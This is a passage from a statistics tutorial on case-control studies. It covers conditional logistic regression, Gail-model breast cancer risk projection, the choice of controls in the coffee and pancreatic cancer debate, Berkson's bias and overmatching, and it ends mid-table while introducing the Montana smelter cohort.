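The software multiplies this expression over all the sets and chooses the β that maximises the product. Anything the sampling added to a set's intercept also cancels, so the method accounts for both the matching and the sampling by outcome.

Suppose a case took two drinks burning hot, one of his controls took one and the other three took none. If each hot drink doubles the odds, the probability that the first man is the case among the five is 4/(4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 44%. If hot drinks have no effect, it is 20%. This set favours a positive slope. A set favours a negative slope if the controls took more hot drinks than the case. If all five took the same number, the probability is 20% for every β, so the set does not affect the estimate of β.

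Matching also makes it impossible to estimate the effect of the matching variable, because a covariate with the same value throughout each set cancels, as the intercepts do. The matching variable can still enter the model through an interaction term. In the Singapore data, the slope for burning-hot drinks changed by −0.0009 for each year of age, with a standard error of 0.018, so the effect showed no sign of varying with age.

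When each case has a single control, the expression becomes 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₀ − x₁))). This is an ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, in which each pair is one observation, its covariate is the difference between case and control, and every outcome is a success. Researchers could therefore fit it with standard software before specialised programs existed. Large strata were harder to fit because the conditional likelihood sums over every way of dividing a stratum's members into cases and controls, and a stratum with ten of each has 184,756 ways. An ordinary intercept is usually good enough for strata that large.

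### Why one intercept per set inflates the slopes

Conditioning is worth doing even though a computer could estimate all 80 intercepts, and matched pairs show why. IARC's chapter uses 63 pairs from a study of endometrial cancer in Los Angeles. In 29 pairs only the case had taken oestrogens, and in 3 pairs only the control had. The conditional estimate of the odds ratio is 29/3, or 9.7, which agrees with the Mantel–Haenszel formula for pairs.

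Now give each pair an intercept and estimate it. In a pair where one woman took oestrogens and the other did not, their log-odds are α + β and α. Exactly one of the two is a case, so the fitted probabilities have to add up to 1. That happens only if the log-odds are equal and opposite, which makes α equal to −β/2. The woman who took oestrogens then has log-odds of β/2. Over all 32 pairs, the fit also has to match the observed odds of 29 to 3 that she is the case. So e^(β/2) = 29/3, and the estimated odds ratio is

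e^β = (29/3)² = 93

The slope is exactly twice what it should be, so a true odds ratio of 2 would tend to come out as 4. Each intercept adjusts to the outcome in its own pair, and the slope doubles to compensate. Recruiting more pairs does not help, because every new pair adds a new intercept and only two people to estimate it from.

Larger sets reduce the bias only gradually. With two cases and two controls in each set, a true odds ratio of 2 tends to come out at about 2.5. With ten of each, the overestimate is still about 4% for a true odds ratio of 2 and 15% for one of 10. Sets of one case and four controls, as in Singapore, inflate the slope for a weak effect by roughly a quarter. The bias is greater for strong effects of uncommon exposures. In sets where exactly one of the five people is exposed, a true odds ratio of 10 would come out at 32.5.

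Breslow's 1996 article compares three analyses of the Singapore men. For the number of drinks taken burning hot, the slopes and the odds ratios they imply are:

| Analysis | Slope per drink | Odds ratio per drink | Odds ratio, three drinks against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.79 | 2.2 | 10.7 |
| Unmatched, one intercept for everyone | 0.76 | 2.1 | 9.8 |
| One estimated intercept per set | 1.12 | 3.1 | 28.8 |

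The crude analysis gives nearly the same result as the conditional one. The analysis that appears to follow the design most closely overstates the slope by 42% and nearly triples the odds ratio for men who took all three drinks burning hot.

### When ignoring the matching does matter

The unmatched analysis worked well partly by luck. Pooling matched sets pulls odds ratios towards 1 when the exposure is more common in some sets than in others. For example, two equally large groups of matched pairs might have 20% and 80% of their controls exposed, with a true odds ratio of 4 in both. The exposed share of the cases is then 50% in the first group and 94% in the second. When the groups are pooled, 72% of the cases and 50% of the controls are exposed, and the odds ratio is 2.6.

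In Singapore, cases and controls had similar average ages within each level of each risk factor. Age was therefore only weakly related to the disease after accounting for the exposures, and leaving it out changed the results little. Breslow and Day present this as a partial explanation because averages can hide more complicated patterns.

Ignoring the matching made more difference in a study of the same cancer on the Caspian coast of Iran. Both the disease and living conditions varied greatly from place to place there, so the researchers matched on village as well as age. Owning a garden was associated with lower risk, with a slope of −0.82 (odds ratio 0.44) in the fully matched analysis and −0.31 (odds ratio 0.74) in the unmatched one. Stratifying by four age groups alone barely changed the unmatched slope. Adding seven regions moved it to −0.61, still well short of the matched result, so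 differences between villages within a region evidently mattered too.

The matched analysis had a larger standard error, 0.25 against 0.19, which seems acceptable for removing a bias of that size. Even when matching was unnecessary, accounting for it loses little precision. For pairs formed at random, with 30% of controls exposed and an odds ratio of 2, the matched estimate is still about 95% as efficient as the pooled one. Breslow and Day therefore recommend that the analysis account for matching whenever the design used it.

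Breslow and Day are less enthusiastic about matching itself. Close matching can force researchers to discard cases that have no suitable control, it adds administrative work, and matching on a variable too closely tied to the exposure can waste information. They suggest that it is often practical to take a random sample of the population, stratified by age, and use regression to adjust for everything else.

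## Breast cancer: recovering absolute risk from outside incidence rates

The Singapore study reported only odds ratios because it had no outside disease rate. For breast cancer, registries publish incidence rates for women of every age, and researchers can combine these with case-control data to estimate an individual woman's absolute risk. Estimating risk over the next 10 or 30 years requires more than correcting an intercept with a single base rate, because incidence rises with age and some women die of other causes first.

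Cornfield's 1951 formulas cover the simplest version. Suppose a disease has rate R in the whole population, a share p of people are exposed, and exposure multiplies the rate by k. If the unexposed rate is I₀, the population rate is the average of the two groups' rates:

R = (1 − p)I₀ + pkI₀, so I₀ = R / [1 + p(k − 1)]

The population rate, R, comes from the registry. The case-control study provides the odds ratio, which is close to the rate ratio k for a rare disease, and the proportion of controls who are exposed, p. If R is 100 per 100,000 a year, p is 0.4 and k is 5, the unexposed rate is 100/(0.6 + 0.4 × 5), or about 38 per 100,000 a year, and the exposed rate is five times that, about 192. Multiplying R by 5 would give 500, which is far too high because R already includes the extra cases among exposed people.

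### The attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not occur if everyone had the unexposed rate. In the example it is (100 − 38)/100, or 62%, and the unexposed rate is R multiplied by one minus this fraction. Despite its name, the fraction can be calculated without assuming that the exposure causes the disease, and the calculation also works for a risk factor that nobody could remove, such as a mother's breast cancer.

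Researchers can also calculate the attributable fraction from the cases. In the example, 77% of cases are exposed. Exposed people get the disease at five times the unexposed rate, so only one in five of their cases would have occurred at the unexposed rate, along with all the cases in unexposed people. One minus the attributable fraction is therefore 0.23 + 0.77/5, or 0.38, as before. With several risk factors, researchers calculate each case's relative risk and average the reciprocals. *Development and external validation of a breast cancer absolute risk prediction model*, which describes a model for Chinese women, credits this formula to Bruzzi and colleagues. The formula is especially useful when researchers have matched controls to cases, since matched controls no longer show how common each exposure is in the population.

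### The Gail model, step by step

The best-known use of this method is a model by the biostatistician Mitchell Gail. In *Projecting individualized probabilities of developing breast cancer for white females*, Gail and colleagues (1989) used case-control data from the Breast Cancer Detection Demonstration Project, an American screening programme, to estimate relative risks for four characteristics: age at first period, age at first live birth, number of previous breast biopsies, and number of first-degree relatives with breast cancer. Biopsies had a weaker association with cancer in women of 50 or over, so the model has separate relative risks for younger and older women.

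*Using Risk Models for Breast Cancer Prevention*, a lecture by Gail (2013), gives the example of a 40-year-old woman who had her first period at 14 and has had no children or biopsies, but whose mother had breast cancer. *Assessing risk of breast cancer in an ethnically South-East Asia population* (Gao, Machin and colleagues, 2012) lists the coefficients needed to calculate her relative risk. Having no children adds 0.437 to its logarithm, having an affected mother adds 0.958, and the interaction between the two subtracts 0.382. The total is 1.014, so her relative risk is e^1.014, or 2.76.

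The next step is to calculate the baseline rate, which is the rate for a woman with none of the risk factors. The attributable fraction is 0.477 below age 50 and 0.474 from age 50, so the baseline is slightly more than half the population rate. Multiplying the baseline by 2.76 gives this woman's own rate. The 1989 version took its population rates from the screening programme. A later version, often called model 2, uses invasive cancer rates from American registries for 1983–87, which Gao and colleagues also list.

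The last step allows for death from other causes. If h is her yearly rate of breast cancer and c is the yearly death rate from everything else, her chance of a diagnosis during a five-year interval is

[h / (h + c)] × [1 − e^(−5(h + c))]

The second factor is the chance that she either develops breast cancer or dies of something else, and the first is the share of that chance due to breast cancer. For ages 40 to 44 they are 1.55% and 58%, which gives 0.9%. For later intervals, the result also has to be multiplied by her chance of reaching that age alive and without breast cancer. With the model 2 rates, the whole calculation is as follows (rates are per 100,000 women a year):

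| Age | Population rate | Baseline rate | Her rate | Deaths from other causes | Her chance of diagnosis in the interval, seen from age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 127 | 66 | 182 | 131 | 0.9% |
| 45–49 | 187 | 98 | 269 | 218 | 1.3% |
| 50–54 | 221 | 116 | 321 | 366 | 1.5% |
| 55–59 | 272 | 143 | 395 | 585 | 1.8% |
| 60–64 | 335 | 176 | 486 | 944 | 2.1% |
| 65–69 | 392 | 207 | 569 | 1,503 | 2.2% |

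Her risk of invasive breast cancer by age 70 is the sum of the last column, 9.8%. If nobody died of other causes, it would be 10.5%. The gap widens with age. In Gail's example of 1,000 women followed from age 60 to 75, the two figures are 5.9% and 6.3%.

For the same woman, Gail's lecture uses the 1989 version and gives a risk of 11.6% by age 70. That version also counts in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and its rates come from women who attended screening. The two percentages are estimates of different risks, so anyone quoting one needs to say which cancers it includes.

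### A threshold for a drug trial

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, which tested whether the drug tamoxifen could prevent the disease in healthy women, soon gave the model a use beyond counselling. According to DenseBreast-info's *Risk Models For Breast Cancer, A Primer*, the trial defined women aged 35 to 59 as at increased risk if the Gail model gave them a five-year risk of at least 1.66%, or if they had a history of lobular carcinoma in situ, a breast abnormality. At the 1983–87 rates, 1.66% is about the average five-year risk of a white American woman in her early sixties. The woman in the example would not have qualified through the model at 40, when her five-year risk was 0.9%, or at 50, when it would be 1.58%.

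Tamoxifen roughly halved the rate of invasive breast cancer in the trial, but it increased endometrial cancer and blood clots in the lung, and probably strokes. We cannot tell from the relative risk alone whether the benefit outweighs these harms, because the benefit depends on how many breast cancers there are to prevent. Gail's lecture gives the example of 10,000 white women aged 40 who have not had a hysterectomy and whose five-year risk of breast cancer is 2%. Tamoxifen would prevent 97 invasive breast cancers and one hip fracture, and cause 16 endometrial cancers, 13 strokes and 15 lung clots, so it would prevent 54 more life-threatening events than it would cause.

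For women in their fifties, the side effects are more common, and at the same 2% risk the expected harms outweigh the benefits. By Gail's calculation, a woman of that age with a uterus can expect to benefit only if her yearly risk is at least about 744 per 100,000, more than twice the trial's entry threshold. Only about 1% of women in their fifties have a risk that high. Gail therefore rejects a single cut-off for all women.

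### When the borrowed rate is wrong

Researchers usually test the model on a cohort by dividing the sum of the women's predicted risks by the number of cancers that occur. This expected-to-observed ratio is 1 if the two totals agree. In the trial's placebo group of 5,969 white women, model 2 predicted 159 invasive cancers and 155 occurred, a ratio of 1.03 (interval 0.88 to 1.21). Costantino and colleagues (1999), in *Validation studies for models projecting the risk of invasive and total breast cancer incidence*, also tested the original model, which covers in situ cancers too. Its ratio was 0.84 overall and 0.66 among women of 60 or over. A plausible reason for this underprediction is that mammography in the 1990s was detecting more in situ cancers than it had in the programme that supplied the rates.

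Less frequent screening can also make the model predict too many cancers. Gail and colleagues (1989) warned that their projections were most reliable for women who planned to be examined about once a year. In *Validation of the Gail et al. model*, Spiegelman and colleagues (1994) applied the model to American nurses, many of whom did not have annual mammograms. It predicted too many cancers at every level of risk, with an overall ratio of predicted to observed cancers of 1.33. Spiegelman and colleagues thought that less frequent screening explained only part of the excess.

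Incidence rates also go out of date. Schonfeld, Pee and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of changing breast cancer incidence rates on the calibration*, tested model 2 on two large American cohorts of postmenopausal white women whose follow-up began in the 1990s, after incidence had changed. They then kept the relative risks and replaced the 1983–87 rates with those for 1995–2003. Gao and colleagues made a similar replacement for women in the screening programme in Singapore, where breast cancer is less common than in the United States, using local rates of breast cancer and of death from other causes.

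| Cohort | Ratio with 1983–87 US rates | Ratio with newer or local rates |
|---|---|---|
| NIH-AARP (United States) | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| PLCO (United States) | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Singapore | 1.67 | 1.00 |

An error of 13% in the total matters near a threshold. Updating the rates moved between 13% and 14% of the American women aged 50 to 55 from below the 1.66% threshold to above it. The woman in the worked example, with a risk of 1.58% at age 50, would cross it if the population rate rose by 6%. Newer rates are not always better, however. The old rates fitted the PLCO cohort well for 2003 to 2006, presumably because incidence had fallen again.

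Replacing the rates helps only if the relative risks hold in the new population. Breslow and Day (1980) gave reasons to expect this. They compared two generations of women in Iceland and found that the later one had 1.66 to 1.81 times the breast cancer rate of the earlier one at every age from the forties to the eighties, while the difference between the rates more than tripled, from 27 to 91 per 100,000. The link between breast cancer and age at first birth was also broadly similar in seven cities and regions from Boston to Tokyo, despite their very different rates.

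The model's exact prediction of the total in Singapore may be partly luck. Gao and colleagues counted only cancers that appeared at least three years after a clear screen, which they say gave these women a lower risk than the general population. That should have made the predictions too high. But they kept the American attributable fraction, which was probably too large for Singapore, where 65% of the women had their first period at 14 or later and fewer than 3% had an affected close relative. Too large a fraction makes the baseline, and so the predictions, too low. The ratio was 0.86 for women in their fifties and 1.21 for women in their sixties, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the total. Among Indian women, the model predicted 10 cancers and 17 occurred.

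An average over many studies can hide even larger errors. *Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) combined the published tests of model 2. The pooled ratio was 0.98 for American women, 1.07 for European women and 2.29 for Asian women. The individual European studies ranged from 0.58 to 2.67, although their pooled ratio was close to 1. The lowest ratio came from a study of women who had just had a positive mammogram, for whom no general population rate could be right. The highest may not be a fair comparison, since Wang and colleagues list it as a test of ten-year predictions with an average follow-up of 3.2 years.

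Some groups need their own relative risks as well as their own incidence rates. Gail, Costantino and colleagues (2007), in *Projecting Individualized Absolute Invasive Breast Cancer Risk in African American Women*, built a separate version of the Gail model from a case-control study of African American women. In a later cohort, it predicted 323 cancers and 350 occurred, but it underestimated risk in women who had had a biopsy. The National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*, the current online version of the Gail model, projects risk over five years and up to age 90.

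Recent studies of other models show that the method is still used and that a shared baseline can misstate risk for some groups. *CBCRisk-Mastectomy* (2026) follows the same steps to estimate a patient's risk of cancer in her other breast, using registry data for 2000–2021 and treating death from the first cancer as a competing cause. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (2025) removed race and ethnicity from an American model of advanced breast cancer. Among women screened every year, this changed the ratio from 1.00 to 1.28 for Asian women and from 1.00 to 0.61 for Black women, so the model without race underestimated the risk in Black women by about two-fifths.

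### Ranking individual women

A model can predict the right number of cancers without identifying who will get them, for example by giving every woman the average risk for her age. The usual measure of how well a model ranks women by risk is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen control. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues' pooled AUCs for model 2 are 0.61 for American women, 0.58 for European women and 0.55 for Asian women.

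The AUC compares cases with controls and does not depend on how many of each researchers recruit, so they can estimate it from a case-control sample. They cannot test predictions of absolute risk with such a sample, so *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* (2026) treats its calibration results as comparisons between models, not as tests of risk in the population.

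The newest results on ranking are no more encouraging. *Threshold-Based Overlap of Breast Cancer High-Risk Classification* (2025), which covers 180,398 women, reports an AUC of about 0.55 for the Gail model, both in women of European ancestry and in women of Asian ancestry, and also finds signs of miscalibration. *A combined risk model shows viability for personalized breast cancer risk assessment* (2025) reports a higher AUC, 0.67, in an Indonesian case-control study. Age probably explains part of that AUC, since the difference in predicted risk between cases and controls became much less statistically significant after adjustment for age and ethnicity.

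Updating the population rate does little to improve the ranking of women by risk, because it raises or lowers the risk of all women of the same age. Ranking is difficult because most cancers occur in women without any strong risk factor. In the Singapore cohort, 225 of the 241 cancers were in women with no affected close relative. Predictions at the extremes can also be unreliable. *Prospective validation of the NCI Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool (Gail Model)* followed 40,000 Australian women and found a ratio of 1.09 overall, but 1.65 for the tenth of women with the highest predicted risks.

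How much this matters depends on the decision. Gail expects that, without tamoxifen, 100,000 women in their fifties with a uterus would have about 590 life-threatening events a year, counting breast cancer and the other conditions the drug affects. Giving tamoxifen only to women the model places above the 744 threshold would prevent 1.4 of these events. If a model could identify exactly who would get breast cancer, doctors could prevent 120. Mammography has fewer serious side effects, so a rough ranking is more useful there. If a health service could afford mammograms for only half of women, choosing them at random would save 50% of the lives that screening everyone would save. Choosing those with the highest Gail risks would save 63%, even after paying for the risk assessments.

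## Coffee and pancreatic cancer: choosing controls

Every odds ratio so far depends on the controls representing the population that produced the cases, and a fitted model can't show whether they do. A 1981 study of pancreatic cancer is a well-known example of how the choice of controls can go wrong.

### The 1981 study

MacMahon, Yen and colleagues (1981), in *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas*, questioned 369 patients with pancreatic cancer and 644 controls about tobacco, alcohol, tea and coffee. They found a weak association with cigarettes, none with alcohol or tea, and a strong one with coffee. After adjustment for smoking, the relative risk compared with drinking no coffee was 1.8 (interval 1.0 to 3.0) for up to two cups a day and 2.7 (1.6 to 4.7) for three or more.

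The team estimated that coffee might account for as much as half of all pancreatic cancer, a disease that killed about 20,000 Americans a year. MacMahon, who had given up coffee, said in *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, an Epi Monitor interview from that spring, that he had held the results back for two years while he thought about them.

The controls were other patients of the physicians treating the cases, in 11 hospitals in Boston and Rhode Island. This was a reasonable choice because a patient of the same doctor would probably have gone to that doctor if they had developed pancreatic cancer. But doctors who treat pancreatic cancer also treat many other digestive diseases. IARC's 1991 review of the study lists the diagnoses of 643 controls, of whom 36% had a digestive disease (117 had a non-cancerous disease and 115 had cancer).

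### How patients who avoid coffee create an association

Critics objected that people with digestive disorders often cut down on coffee, because it upsets them or because a doctor has told them to. If so, the controls drank less coffee than the population, and cases who drank ordinary amounts looked like heavy coffee drinkers by comparison.

In the invented table below, coffee has no effect on pancreatic cancer, and 90% of both the population and the cases drink it. A third of the controls have digestive diseases, and only 70% of them drink coffee, compared with 90% of the controls with other diseases.

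| | Coffee drinkers | Non-drinkers | Odds ratio, cases against this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 360 | 40 | |
| Controls with other diseases | 360 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Controls with digestive diseases | 140 | 60 | 3.9 |
| All controls | 500 | 100 | 1.8 |

The rarer non-drinkers are, the easier it is to produce a large odds ratio. If 95% of the population drank coffee and 75% of the digestive patients did, the odds ratio would be 2.5. Those figures are plausible, since 93% of the controls in another American study from 1981 drank coffee.

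MacMahon admitted to The Epi Monitor that his team had missed this point before publication, but he stood by the controls. The interviewers had asked about coffee drinking before the current illness began. Pancreatic cancer also starts with digestive symptoms, so he thought patients with other digestive diseases might even be the fairer comparison. The association remained when he left them out, although the relative risks fell.

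Asking about earlier habits helps if the illness is recent, but not if a patient gave up coffee years ago because of a chronic complaint. The fall in the relative risks is what the critics' explanation predicts. The results for men also fit that explanation quite well. Their relative risks were 2.6 for one or two cups a day, 2.3 for three or four and 2.6 for five or more, as expected if the controls included too many non-drinkers. MacMahon attributed the lack of a trend in men to chance, and women did show one, with relative risks of 1.6, 3.3 and 3.1.

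*Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)* (Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues, 1986) reported the same team's results for a new series of 172 patients. MacMahon had planned to add controls from the general population, but IARC describes only hospital controls, who were again patients of the same physicians and often had digestive diseases. Even so, the relative risks for one to four cups a day were between 1.0 and 1.3. Only people who drank at least five cups had clearly higher estimates, 2.4 for men and 2.2 for women, with borderline statistical significance. Since similar controls no longer produced the original association at one or two cups, the controls with digestive diseases were probably not the only reason for the 1981 result.

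### Where the evidence stands

Other researchers tried different controls. In a Swedish study that IARC describes, Norell and colleagues compared 99 cases with hernia patients and with people from the same parishes. For five or more cups a day, the relative risk was 1.9 with the hospital controls and 1.0 with the population controls. This difference is only weak evidence for the critics' point, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the estimates for two to four cups were almost the same (1.7 and 1.6). Mack and colleagues used neighbours as controls in Los Angeles and found a relative risk of 2.0 for five or more cups, which fell to 1.6 after adjusting for smoking. Smoking therefore explained part of the association and may have explained more than the adjustment removed.

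Cohort studies avoid problems with controls and with biased memories of past coffee drinking. In *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers*, Zhou, Kuan and colleagues (2018) followed 309,797 British women who had never smoked, which also removed most of the concern about smoking. Of these women, 962 developed pancreatic cancer. *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer* gives the study's relative risk for five or more cups a day as 0.87 (interval 0.64 to 1.18). In an American cohort of 457,366 adults, the relative risk for six or more cups was 1.24 (0.93 to 1.65).

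IARC's *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018) reviewed 20 cohort studies and 22 case-control studies that had adjusted for smoking, and found no evidence of an association. *Coffee Consumption and Its Potential Implications for Digestive Tract Carcinogenesis*, a 2026 review, reaches much the same conclusion.

Genetic evidence adds less. *Coffee and Risk of Pancreatic Cancer* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used genetic variants associated with coffee drinking as a stand-in for coffee, since smoking or illness cannot change a person's genes. The odds ratio per daily cup was 1.10, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.40. The upper limit would compound to 2.7 for three cups, so this result alone could not rule out the 1981 estimate.

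### Three principles for choosing controls

Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues set out the usual principles in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (1992). One is the study-base principle, which says that controls should represent the population from which the cases arose, over the period in which they arose. If a control had developed the disease during that period, the study should have been able to include them as a case. Each of the 1981 controls may well have met that test, but as a group they probably drank less coffee than the study base.

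The deconfounding principle is that other causes of the disease should not distort the comparison. Researchers can measure these causes and adjust for them, match on them, or restrict the study to people who do not differ in them, as Zhou and colleagues did with smoking.

The principle of comparable accuracy is that errors in measuring exposure should be similar in cases and controls. This is hard to achieve with pancreatic cancer because patients die quickly. In a Baltimore study by Gold and colleagues, only 25% of the interviews about cases were with the patients themselves. The rest were with spouses or other relatives, who may not know how much coffee the patient drank at work.

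These principles can conflict. *Methodological Approaches to Evaluate Teratogenic Risk Using Birth Defect Registries* notes a trade-off in hospital-based studies between representing the study base and getting comparable accuracy. Hospital controls answer questions in the same setting as the cases and have similar reasons to think about their past habits, but they may represent the study base less well than a random sample of the population.

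How hard it is to satisfy the study-base principle depends on whether the researcher defines the base or the cases first. If the researcher first defines the base as a cohort or everyone on a register, controls are easy to draw at random from a list. For example, *The association between air pollution exposure and childhood cancer* describes how researchers have drawn controls from California's birth rolls. It is harder to find all the cases, or at least a set whose inclusion does not depend on exposure.

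If a researcher starts with patients at certain hospitals, the cases are easy to find but the base is hypothetical. The base is everyone who would have gone to those hospitals if they had developed the disease. Who that includes depends on distance, money, referral habits and reputation. A random sample of the city's residents may not represent this base, because some residents would have gone elsewhere and some cases came from outside the city.

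### Hospital, neighbourhood and population controls

In *Is Opium a Real Risk Factor for Esophageal Cancer*, Shakeri, Kamangar and colleagues (2012) compared two kinds of controls in Golestan, a province in north-eastern Iran. The pilot phase of their study had 130 cases of oesophageal cancer and 260 hospital controls, mostly patients in for elective surgery or injuries. The main phase had 300 cases and 571 controls, picked at random from a census list of each case's village or urban neighbourhood. The same team interviewed everyone.

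| | Hospital controls | Neighbourhood controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cases who had used opium | 35% | 30% |
| Controls who had used opium | 28% | 18% |
| Adjusted odds ratio | 1.09 (0.63 to 1.87) | 1.77 (1.17 to 2.68) |
| Odds ratio using the cases from both phases | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 2.05 (1.43 to 2.93) |

The difference between 1.09 and 1.77 could be due to chance (p = 0.15), but the researchers could also check the controls against a large cohort study in the same area. After allowing for age, sex and ethnicity, 17% of the cohort used opium, compared with 16% of the neighbourhood controls and 23% of the hospital controls. People in the area traditionally take opium for pain, and users seem more prone to accidents, which may explain why hospital patients used more of it. The two kinds of controls gave similar results for cigarettes and chewing tobacco. A control group can thus be suitable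 for one exposure but not for another in the same study.

Population controls are better in principle, but many people don't want to take part. To find controls for about 200 cases, Gold and colleagues made 37,033 calls to 20,706 telephone numbers, and only about half of the eligible people agreed. In INTERPHONE, an international study of mobile phones and brain tumours, 54% of controls participated, and *The MOBI-Kids Study Protocol* reports that participation was related to phone use. If 60% of regular phone users but only 48% of other people agreed to be controls, and participation among the cases did not depend on phone use, then harmless phone use would have an odds ratio of 0.8 and would appear to protect against tumours. MOBI-Kids, a later study of young people, used appendicitis patients as controls instead.

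### Berkson's bias

Hospital controls can give misleading results even if their illness has nothing to do with the exposure. This happens when the exposure itself puts people in hospital, a problem that Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, described in 1946.

Suppose the exposure is diabetes, and 20% of people have it whether or not they have the disease under study. Take 1,000 people with that disease and 1,000 with a minor condition that will serve as the control diagnosis. The disease sends 50% of those who have it to hospital, the minor condition sends 10%, and diabetes independently sends 20%. A person with both the disease and diabetes stays out of hospital only if neither leads to admission, so the chance of admission is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. For a person with the minor condition and diabetes, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

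| | With diabetes | Without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| All people with the disease | 200 | 800 |
| All people with the minor condition | 200 | 800 |
| Hospital cases | 120 | 400 |
| Hospital controls | 56 | 80 |

In the population, the odds ratio is 1. In the hospital, it is (120 × 80)/(400 × 56), or 0.43, so diabetes appears to more than halve the odds of the disease. Diabetes makes admission 1.2 times as likely for the cases but 2.8 times as likely for the controls, because few people go to hospital for the minor condition alone. If the two ratios were equal, the odds ratio in the hospital would also be 1. Shakeri and colleagues suspected a bias of this kind in Golestan, where 48% of the controls with injuries used opium.

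### Overmatching

Poorly chosen controls differ from the cases in misleading ways, but making the two groups as similar as possible can lead to overmatching, which means matching on the wrong variable. The harm from overmatching depends on how that variable is related to the exposure and the disease.

Matching on a factor that is associated with the exposure but does not affect the disease wastes data. Suppose half of all people drink coffee, but 90% do in some workplaces and 10% in others, and workplace has no effect on the disease. A matched analysis uses only the pairs in which one person drinks coffee and the other does not. If coffee has no effect either, these make up 50% of random pairs but only 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) of pairs from the same workplace, so matching on workplace would require nearly three times as many pairs for the same precision. Choosing controls from the same neighbourhood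 as the cases causes the same problem for exposures that neighbours share, such as drinking water.

Matching on a consequence of the exposure can remove a real effect. Suppose high blood pressure quadruples the risk of a stroke, and 60% of people who eat a lot of salt have it, compared with 30% of other people. If salt acts in no other way, eating a lot of it raises the risk by a factor of (0.4 + 0.6 × 4)/(0.7 + 0.3 × 4), or 1.47. But if each control has the same blood pressure as the case, the odds ratio for salt is 1. Ignoring the matching in the analysis does not restore the effect, because high blood pressure, and therefore high salt intake, is already too common among the chosen controls.

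Matching on a step towards diagnosis is harder to judge. Oestrogens can cause vaginal bleeding, and when doctors investigate the bleeding they may find endometrial cancer. A researcher might therefore take as controls only women whom doctors had examined for bleeding and found free of cancer. If bleeding is four times as common in women who take oestrogens, the odds of oestrogen use among these controls are four times too high, and a true odds ratio of 6 falls to 1.5. The restriction makes sense only if many cancers would otherwise go undetected, so that oestrogens mainly lead to the diagnosis of existing cancers. If nearly all the cancers would cause bleeding and be diagnosed anyway, the restriction makes a real risk look smaller than it is.

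### Why reweighting cannot repair the controls

Sampling fractions show what these biases have in common. Let f₁ and f₀ be the fractions of exposed and unexposed cases who enter the study, and g₁ and g₀ the same fractions for non-cases. Then

odds ratio in the sample = true odds ratio × (f₁/f₀) / (g₁/g₀)

In the invented coffee study, f₁ and f₀ are equal. The population has nine drinkers for every non-drinker but the controls have only five, so g₁/g₀ is 5/9 and the odds ratio is 9/5, or 1.8.

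An intercept correction can make the overall risk match a known base rate, but it leaves the slope for coffee at log(1.8). Weighting all the controls by one over their overall sampling fraction doesn't change the slope either, because it multiplies the counts of drinkers and non-drinkers among the controls by the same number. Weights would work if the researcher knew g₁ and g₀ separately, but they can't be estimated from the study's data. The counts of 360, 40, 500 and 100 would fit equally well if coffee were harmless and the controls were badly chosen, or if the controls were chosen perfectly and coffee raised the odds by 80%.

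The missing information has to come from outside the study. A researcher can try a range of plausible values for g₁/g₀ and see how much the odds ratio changes, or find out how common the exposure is in the study base. In Golestan, the standardised prevalence of opium use was 23% among the hospital controls and 17% in the cohort, so the odds of use were about 1.46 times as high among the hospital controls. Multiplying the hospital-based odds ratio of 1.09 by 1.46 gives 1.6, fairly close to the 1.77 from the neighbourhood controls. This rough calculation was possible only because a cohort had already measured opium use in the population the controls were supposed to represent.

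## Montana smelter workers: drawing controls from a cohort over time

In Golestan, researchers could check their controls against a cohort in the same area. Researchers who have a cohort can also draw their controls from it, so they know exactly which population the controls represent. They must still decide when during follow-up to draw the controls, because the timing determines whether their odds ratio equals a ratio of odds, risks or rates.

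### The smelter workers

Metal miners had an unusually high rate of respiratory cancer, and either airborne radiation or arsenic could have caused it. Smelters have more arsenic in the air and almost no radiation, so Lee and Fraumeni studied smelter workers in Montana. Breslow and Day (1987) describe and reanalyse the data in *Statistical Methods in Cancer Research*. The cohort consists of 8,045 men who had worked at a smelter for at least a year before the end of 1956. Company records listed each man's jobs, and measurements in the smelters gave each work area a score from 1 to 10 for arsenic trioxide in the air. Areas that scored 8 to 10, such as the arsenic roaster, counted as heavy exposure, and those that scored 4 to 7 as moderate.

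From 1938 to 1963, 142 of the men died of respiratory cancer. By September 1977 the number had reached 288, and the researchers had lost track of about a tenth of the cohort.

A smelter worker's exposure changes as he ages. He might have spent no time in an area of heavy exposure by age 40 and 15 years there by 60. A fair analysis therefore compares each man who died with other men as they were at the same age. Breslow and Day sorted the 142 deaths by age and calendar period into 91 groups. For each group they listed the risk set, which is everyone in the cohort who was alive and under observation at that age during that period. The risk sets contained 322 survivors on average and ranged from 17 men at age 84 to 880 at age 40.

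The same man appears in several risk sets, so analyzing the 142 deaths with the full risk sets requires processing about 30,000 records. In the 1980s, fitting one model to the whole cohort usually took an overnight computer run. Sampling twenty controls from each risk set would reduce the 30,000 records to fewer than 2,000.

Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle, but the same sampling saves money when measuring each person's exposure requires a laboratory test on stored blood or an expert's review of old records. The Montana exposure data covered everyone, so results from samples can be compared with those from the full cohort.

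### When to choose the controls

Imagine that researchers follow 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people for ten years. Nobody drops out, and 400 of the exposed and 200 of the unexposed fall ill. The odds of exposure among the cases are 400/200, or 2, in any design. The odds among the controls depend on when the researchers choose them:

| Sampling scheme | Who can be a control | Exposed to unexposed among possible controls | Odds ratio in the study | What it equals |
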